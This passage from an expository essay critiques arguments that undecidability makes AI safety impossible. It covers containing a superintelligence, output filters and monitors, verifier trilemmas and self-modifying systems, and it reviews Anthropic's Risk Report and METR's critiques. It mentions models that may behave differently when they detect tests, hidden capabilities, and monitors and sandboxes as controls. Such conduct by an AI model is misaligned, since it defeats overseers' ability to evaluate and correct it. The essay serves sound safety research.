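Zenil and colleagues object that nobody can be sure such predictions will hold for all starting states and any number of steps. This is a fair worry about patterns that have only been observed, but Israeli and Goldenfeld checked every combination of three neighbouring blocks, which for blocks of three cells means 512 cases. If all 512 pass, the coarse rule is correct for every starting row and any number of steps.

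Even the almost empty description of rule 110 could be valuable. If 01010 were the forbidden string, the description would amount to a proof that a system able to carry out any computation never produces that string after the start.

### Predicting a more capable system

Chess programs are unpredictable in a different way. A strong program's developers cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could do so would play as well as the program. They can still confidently predict that it will beat them.

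Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, generalises this to a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict all of its decisions.
2. The person could then make the same decisions.
3. That would make the person as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

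*Vinge's principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, holds that a weaker mind cannot predict all the decisions of a stronger one. It implies that designers have to approve a system more capable than they are without knowing exactly what it will do.

The proof assumes that people predict by reasoning alone. Someone with a copy of a chess program can predict its moves by running the copy with the same settings, without knowing how to play chess well. The proof also shows only that some decisions are unpredictable. For example, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal. The proof does not imply that the unpredictable decisions are the dangerous ones.

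Yampolskiy quotes several people who think that much remains predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that we could infer a good deal about a future run by superintelligences from their values. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that the laws of physics rule out some possibilities. The website Arbital describes *Vingean uncertainty*, in which observers of a very capable program become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the outcome.

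Yampolskiy accepts that we can make some predictions and build safer AI, but concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility". This follows only if safety requires predicting each action. If a chess program lists the legal moves and always picks one of them, it never makes an illegal move. A proof of this covers every game and still holds if a far stronger player chooses from the list.

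Yampolskiy's better point is that there are many ways to reach a goal, and most of them have bad side effects. Knowing that a system will achieve its goal is therefore little reassurance, and none if the goal is wrong. People also need limits on how the system pursues its goal. The rules of chess set those limits exactly, but for an agent with internet access someone has to write them, which is the specification problem again.

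Yampolskiy also quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write that we cannot verify that code will always have desirable properties "unless we execute the code, and observe its behavior". This confuses undecidability with irreducibility. Running an irreducible system for n steps reveals what happens at step n. But no run can show that a program will behave well forever or on infinitely many inputs, whereas a proof sometimes can, without running the program.

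### Wolfram on AI

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram writes that experiments with cellular automata convinced him that undecidability is far more common than people had assumed. In the book's online edition, he suggests that human thought is often computationally irreducible too. In essays published in 2023, he applied irreducibility to AI. He wrote that people who restrict AI systems to computations simple enough to foresee lose much of what the systems could do for them, but those who allow irreducible computation should expect surprises.

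There is such a trade-off, since people use computers mainly to get answers they don't already have. But a surprising answer need not be wrong or dangerous. Hardly anyone can foresee the product of two 50-digit numbers, yet engineers can prove that a multiplication circuit always computes it correctly.

Irreducibility is also less of a problem for AI than for the weather. A weather forecast has to arrive before the weather it predicts, so forecasters have to be faster than the atmosphere. With an AI agent, developers can let the model produce a command, then hold and inspect it before carrying it out, as the monitors described earlier do. This slows the agent down, and the inspection may miss something, but it doesn't require a shortcut for predicting what the model will produce.

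### An argument that misalignment is inevitable

In April 2026 the journal *PNAS Nexus* published a paper that combines several of these ideas. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim to prove that perfect alignment of AI agents with human values is mathematically unattainable. A preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), states some of the premises more fully. The argument goes as follows:

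1. An AI with general intelligence must be computationally universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation.
2. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, it will encounter true statements that it cannot prove. It then has to rely on heuristics or outside data, which makes its behaviour unpredictable.
3. Any system of constraints on the AI is incomplete as well, so no finite hierarchy of controls can make it fully predictable.
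4. No algorithm can decide whether an AI agent's outputs will eventually settle down.
5. For the same reason, nobody can steer an AI's behaviour.
6. Misalignment is therefore inevitable, and people should manage it by having many different agents keep each other in check.

An agent with unlimited memory can be universal, meaning it can compute anything computable, but safety often depends on what it can do with the results. A Python interpreter with enough memory can run any computation, but it cannot send an email from a computer with no network connection.

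The step from incompleteness to unpredictability is also weak. A program can search for a proof for a fixed number of steps and answer "unknown" if it finds none. Its behaviour on unprovable statements is then predictable, because it always answers "unknown". Heuristics are algorithms too, and using them does not by itself make a program unpredictable.

A system can be constrained without being fully predictable. The seL4 kernel can run any program, including universal ones, and its proofs still show that it can keep those programs from changing each other's data. The theory behind the proofs is incomplete, but it only has to be strong enough to prove this one property.

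The paper's *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* contains the undecidability proof. It describes an agent that simulates a Turing machine M on input x and whose outputs settle only if M halts. We could write the agent's output in round t like this:

```
A(t):
    simulate M on x for t steps
    if M has halted by then: return "yes"
    if t is even: return "yes"
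    else: return "no"
```

If M halts, the agent eventually says "yes" in every round. Otherwise, the agent alternates between "yes" and "no" forever. An algorithm that could decide for every agent whether its outputs settle would therefore solve the halting problem. This part of the proof is correct.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues then extend the result to "any LLM AI agent", but this reverses the quantifiers. For example, an agent that always says "yes" obviously settles.

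Whether an agent's outputs settle also doesn't determine whether it is aligned, since it could settle on a harmful answer or alternate forever between two harmless ones. We can see at once that the agent A, for example, will never say anything except "yes" or "no". If both answers are harmless, we can prove that A is harmless even though we may be unable to tell whether its outputs will settle.

Replacing "settles" with "is aligned" would not fix the argument. If no agent could be aligned, an algorithm could decide alignment correctly by always outputting "no". Alignment can be undecidable only if some agents are aligned and others are not. A proof that alignment is undecidable would therefore refute the claim that every agent is inevitably misaligned.

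The claim about steering is wrong because we can change a system's behaviour without being able to predict what it would otherwise do. Anyone can force A to settle by adding a rule that it must repeat its previous answer from round 1,000 onwards. The same rule works for every agent that answers in each round, even though no algorithm can decide which of them would have settled without it.

Chaos can even make steering easier. Under the rule 4x(1 − x), a value of 3/4 stays at 3/4, but any small error doubles at each step, so x soon moves away from 3/4. Tiny corrections at every step can hold it there without a long-range forecast. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke developed a general method for this in *Controlling Chaos* (1990).

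The paper's experiments are evidence that AI agents can be steered to some extent. Language models debated ten ethical questions, such as whether to ban factory farming, while a person or other models tried to change their positions. Open models changed their positions often and commercial ones rarely. In King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), the senior author, Hector Zenil, says that strong AI "cannot be fully controlled or predicted" but that agents can influence one another, which is a weaker claim than saying that steering is impossible.

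The case for diversity does not depend on the impossibility proof. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that if agents' objectives are independent, the probability that all of them become harmful falls exponentially with their number. For ten independent agents that each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, that probability is one in ten billion, but the probability that at least one becomes harmful is about 65%. More agents help only if the others can stop a harmful one in time, and agents trained on similar data may fail together.

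The experiments measured changes of opinion in 1,029 debate comments. They did not test whether some agents could prevent others from doing damage. The comparison between open and commercial models is also uncertain, because two AI models tried to influence the open group, while a single human expert tried to influence the commercial one.

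## Arguments from undecidability in AI safety

Several papers and many online posts use the halting problem or Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can make AI safe, or that nobody can show it is safe. Most give a valid proof but then draw a conclusion that needs further assumptions.

### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. It has four steps:

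1. No algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm people.
2. A superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, its input may contain any program, and it has at least one way of harming people.
3. Containing it means stopping it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise.
4. Containment therefore requires an algorithm that does not exist.

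The claim about harm is correct. The proof uses a program that runs a machine T on an input I and then does something harmful, so it is the earlier program W with harm in place of the forbidden string. The proof even grants that somebody has defined harm precisely, so a better definition would not help. (The paper also applies Rice's theorem to intelligence without checking that intelligence is a semantic property, which is what Fox objects to.)

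The argument needs the second step because the theorem is about all programs, while people want to contain one particular machine. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that the problems people want solved don't require one that does. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing which ones.

This reply was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because coding agents now write and run new programs all the time. But for the argument to work, an agent must be able to run any program, and those programs must be able to trigger the harmful action. If an agent runs its programs in a sandbox without a network connection, none of them can make a bank transfer from there, whether or not they halt.

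Suppose an AI runs every program it receives, including any harmful commands the program contains. Then no algorithm can decide for every input whether the AI will do harm. But it is easy to tell that the AI is not safe to release, because some short program would make it do harm at once.

The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires letting the AI run whenever it is harmless. The theorem doesn't rule out a guard that blocks all harmful behaviour but sometimes blocks harmless behaviour too. The simplest such guard never lets the AI run. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a version of this, locking the AI in a cage that blocks all signals, and object that people would lose the AI's benefits. They proved that nobody can contain every such system without sometimes blocking something harmless, which is a much weaker claim than their title makes.

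They respond reasonably to the suggestion that developers build a more restricted system. They write that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, but that a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change needs the state of the world as its input. Restricting it may remove what makes it useful. This is a serious point about usefulness, but it doesn't follow from computability theory.

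They also expect a superintelligence to be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation. This reason is weaker, because seL4 was written in such a language and was still verified. They illustrate the difficulty with about 40 five-state Turing machines that nobody had proved to run forever, but the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the five-state machines three years after the paper.

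For practical purposes, Alfonseca and colleagues expect "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. A sound verifier can limit its errors to false alarms. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that computability theory cannot settle whether a superintelligence would be as safe in practice as the phone apps we run without any guarantee. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk.

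### Filtering a model's output

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, start from the same theorem and reach a more constructive conclusion:

1. Suppose that an algorithm, the judge, can tell for any input and output whether the output is acceptable, and that every input has some acceptable output.
2. No algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether all its outputs are acceptable to the judge.
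3. However, a developer can put any model that always halts inside a filter, and the combined system's outputs will always be acceptable.
4. Developers should therefore build the guarantee into a system from the start, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards.

The filter is short:

```
filtered(i):
    o = model(i)
    if judge(i, o) == "yes":
        return o
    else:
        return fallback(i)
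```

Here `fallback` gives an answer that the judge accepts. If no such answer is known beforehand, the filter can find one by trying every possible text in order. The proof that `filtered` is safe assumes nothing about the model except that it halts.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024, preprint) says explicitly that the lack of a general verification method does not prevent people from constructing a provably aligned AI. Reporting the paper as a proof that verifying AI is impossible therefore misrepresents it.

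The preprint overstates what halting achieves by claiming that it also makes a system's other properties decidable. The earlier program D always halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program like it whether that program ever outputs B. The claim is correct for the paper's feedforward networks because their inputs also have a fixed length. The filter avoids the problem because it judges only one output at a time.

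If the model never halts, its output never reaches the judge. This can happen when a developer puts a language model in an agent loop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They want around 2⁸⁰ possible states, which a very large computing effort could check, and around 32 final states, so that human experts could examine each one. They also suggest penalising the agent for running too long, but a counter is safer because a trained agent may not learn to avoid the penalty.

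Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, which is an instance of the specification gap. If the judge is a language model, the filter guarantees only that this model approves of every output.

A perfect judge may not be computable. Suppose a coding agent outputs a program, and the program is acceptable if it never does harm when run. A judge that always answered correctly would be a general verifier, which cannot exist. A usable judge for code therefore has to reject some harmless programs.

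Melo and colleagues also propose building systems from parts and operations proved to preserve the desired property. This works well for halting, because a finite chain of steps halts if each step does. It is harder for other properties. For example, if one part outputs only the first half of the string B and another outputs only the second half, neither part outputs B, but a system that joins their outputs does.

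### Certifying behaviour on every input

Agarwal presents a "trilemma", according to which no verifier for AI alignment can be sound, complete and fast. The argument combines two barriers:

1. A sound and complete verifier cannot be fast, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and verifying Turing-complete systems is undecidable.
2. A fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs. Some aligned system and some misaligned one will agree on all of them, so a sound verifier has to reject both.
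3. The two barriers are independent, so removing one would leave the other in place.

The first barrier holds in the worst case if P ≠ NP. The second assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by running it, and the paper's own example shows why this matters. A system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed setting θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between these values, so tests on other inputs cannot distinguish them. But a verifier that can read θ only needs to compare it with 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and very fast.

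The barriers are not independent either. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could read a ReLU network's weights and decide whether it meets a linear specification, without trying every input. The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, but it follows from the first barrier alone.

Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to keep its output at 0.5 or above on a square region of inputs. Interval analysis certified a smaller square covering 49% of the region but could not certify one covering 64%. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma. However, interval bounds are often too loose, and a complete verifier could easily determine whether such a small network keeps its output at 0.5 or above on the larger square.

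The second barrier does apply to outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but Agarwal notes that this figure came from an internal set of prompts and guarantees nothing about other prompts. Agarwal sensibly recommends that every safety claim state which inputs it covers and what kind of error remains possible.

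### Systems that modify themselves

Besides its argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, contains an argument about self-modification:

1. A rule for self-modification is an algorithm that turns each program into its next version.
2. For certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification leaves its safety status unchanged.
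3. So even if we know that a program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be.
4. Lasting certification is therefore possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and such systems are not general.

The second step applies Rice's theorem correctly, but the third doesn't follow from it. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it halts on every input. Its next version gives the old answer on input 0 and runs forever on all other inputs. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The undecidability comes entirely from programs that nobody knows to be safe.

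A different rule does make the third step true. Let a safe program be one that answers every input and never answers B, and let the next version of a program p be:

```
next(y):
    read a machine M and its input from p's answer to 0
    simulate M for y steps
    if M has halted by then:
        return B
    else:
        return "ok"
```

Suppose a program answers every input with a description of M and M's input. We know this program is safe, but its next version is safe exactly when M never halts.

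Developers don't have to let a system modify itself by such a rule, however. Suppose that a system can replace its model any number of times but cannot change the filter around it, which blocks B and stops the model after a time limit. The system can keep computing new functions forever, and a single proof covers every version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply when self-modification is restricted, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. The conclusion that only narrow systems can have lasting certificates therefore depends largely on defining a general system as one that can modify itself without restriction.

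The paper also argues that one AI cannot solve the problem by supervising another, because a weaker supervisor has blind spots and an equally capable one needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But the proof about blind spots, like Agarwal's second barrier, assumes that the supervisor sees only the outputs on some inputs. A small proof checker can check a proof about all inputs, even if a far more capable system wrote it. The chain of supervisors can therefore end with a program short enough for people to verify, if the AI can find a proof.

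One of the paper's practical warnings is sound. If a system starts using its new version before the check is complete, it acts unchecked in the meantime. The remedy is to make the system wait for the check to finish before it switches. The paper also notes that its results do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

### An AI that may answer "don't know"

Many arguments from undecidability fail because a verifier can decline to answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, allow for this. They use three definitions:

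- An AI is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no AI can be all three. In the simplest case, the AI, called A, always answers in finite time. We ask it whether this program halts:

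```
puzzle():
    if A(puzzle) == "halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If A answers "halts", `puzzle` runs forever, so the answer is false. A safe A therefore gives some other answer, and `puzzle` halts. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this in two lines, but a safe A can never answer "halts", so it fails on a problem that a human can solve.

The proof is correct and does not need infinite tasks. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, given that A is safe. A itself must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. They also relax the definition of safety so that A can give probabilities that are wrong by up to 0.25. Even then, if A always halts, there is a program that halts with probability at least 99% but for which A must always abstain.

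How much the result matters depends on how AGI is defined. The human can solve the puzzle by assuming that A is safe, just as we proved `seeker` safe by assuming that the theory T was sound. A can prove "if A is safe, then `puzzle` halts", but it can't give the verdict "halts" on its own.

People have the same limitation. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will halt, and loops forever if she says yes. If Alice never makes a false claim, she cannot say yes, but Bob can correctly say that the program halts. By the same standard, Alice would not count as generally intelligent. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior to AI, and they point out that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

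Their definition of safety also has little to do with harm. An AI that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent is safe in this sense because it says nothing false.

### Recurring errors

The most common error is to swap the quantifiers. *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) considers a hypothetical oracle that determines whether a language model will ever advocate violence. It then describes a model that simulates a Turing machine, writes one harmless sentence for each step, and advocates violence if the machine halts. This shows that no oracle works for every model. But the post concludes that it is impossible to guarantee that a model never advocates violence, even though that guarantee is possible for a model that can output only chess moves. The PNAS Nexus paper by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues makes the same mistake about AI agents.

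The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* applies the theorem to agents that read each other's source code. It was prompted by Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI threatens people who did not help to create it. The post argues that one agent can't blackmail another because it can't reliably determine from the other's code how the other makes decisions.

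The replies point out that proofs about particular programs are possible, and that proof languages such as Coq accept only programs that halt. The other agent's goals also matter, because an agent that wants to be trusted can write simple code and attach a proof, while one with something to hide can make its code very hard to analyse.

A second error is to assume that a trained network is an arbitrary program. A network of fixed size belongs to a restricted class of programs to which, as explained earlier, Rice's theorem does not apply. According to one version of this argument, which also appears in online forums, no trained AI can be proved safe because training produces numbers that nobody understands and no non-trivial fact about an arbitrary program can be proved. This confuses two meanings of "arbitrary": that nobody chose the individual weights, and that the program could be any program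 at all.

Some people then conclude that no trained AI can be aligned. This treats "not provably safe" as "unsafe". The program `seeker` is a counterexample, since it is safe but the theory it searches cannot prove that it is safe.

Others wrongly treat the lack of a guarantee as a lack of evidence. Antivirus products come with no guarantee, but tests on thousands of samples are good evidence that they stop most malware. Evidence about AI may be weaker, especially if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. How much weaker depends on the model and the tests, so it can't be worked out from computability theory.

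The opposite error is to dismiss the theorems altogether. One reply to the forum post about source code rejects Turing's proof as a trick that forces the solver into a paradox. But `contrary` is an ordinary program that anyone could write if a halting checker existed, and the hard cases N and W do not refer to any checker. Others dismiss the theorems because real computers are finite, but a finite computer can still be impractical to verify. Someone who makes either mistake might believe a company that claims to sell a perfect test for every possible AI agent.

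### A broader case against alignment

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that verification has limits, citing Agarwal's results and the undecidability of non-trivial properties of general programs. The paper relies on Rice's theorem indirectly, without naming it. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that restricted systems may be easy to verify.

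The paper also cites Alfonseca and colleagues for the claim that no algorithm can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. Their theorem is about whether running a program will ever cause harm. It is easier for a monitor to check each proposed command against a computable rule, though the rule may not capture every kind of harm.

Most of Großmann's case does not depend on undecidability. It includes evidence that training rewards imperfect substitutes for what people want, that models can behave differently when observed, and that agents that each behave well can produce bad results as a group. A very low failure rate can also produce many failures. A system that fails once in a million uses, and is used 100 million times a day, fails about 100 times a day.

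### The strongest surviving argument

One argument from undecidability does hold:

1. A developer chooses a single test in advance. The test always finishes and never passes an unsafe system.
2. The systems it has to judge may include any program whatever, for instance because adversaries submit them, an agent writes them, or a system modifies itself without restriction.
3. The test will therefore reject some safe systems, and this will remain true however much the developer improves it.

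In a better version of the forum argument about trained networks, defenders reply to critics that a proof about one program is not enough, because developers need a method that works on whatever their training produces. Developers do need such a method. For networks of a fixed size, a complete test exists in principle, but nobody has a practical one for large models. For agents with unlimited memory that write and run their own code, no complete test exists even in principle.

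How much this matters depends on which safe systems the test rejects. The rejections are a minor problem if developers can easily change a rejected system and try again, as programmers do with type checkers, but a severe one if the test rejects every system capable enough to be useful. At present, no large language model could pass a sound test for "never helps anyone make a nerve agent". The obstacles are the lack of a precise definition and the effort a proof would take, and Rice's theorem adds little to them.

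### How developers argue for safety now

AI companies do not claim to have proved that their most capable models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Its main claims are that the models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and an assessment of the models themselves. The report also relies on monitoring and sandboxes to limit the damage if these judgements are wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

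In October, three researchers at the evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology.

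Whether such a methodology is good enough is an empirical question that depends on how capable the models are, how well the tests work and how reliable the monitoring is. Rice's theorem applied equally to much weaker models that worried nobody, so it can't explain why these models might be dangerous. Better evidence could reduce doubts about them without any change in what is decidable.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that automates AI research was low for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
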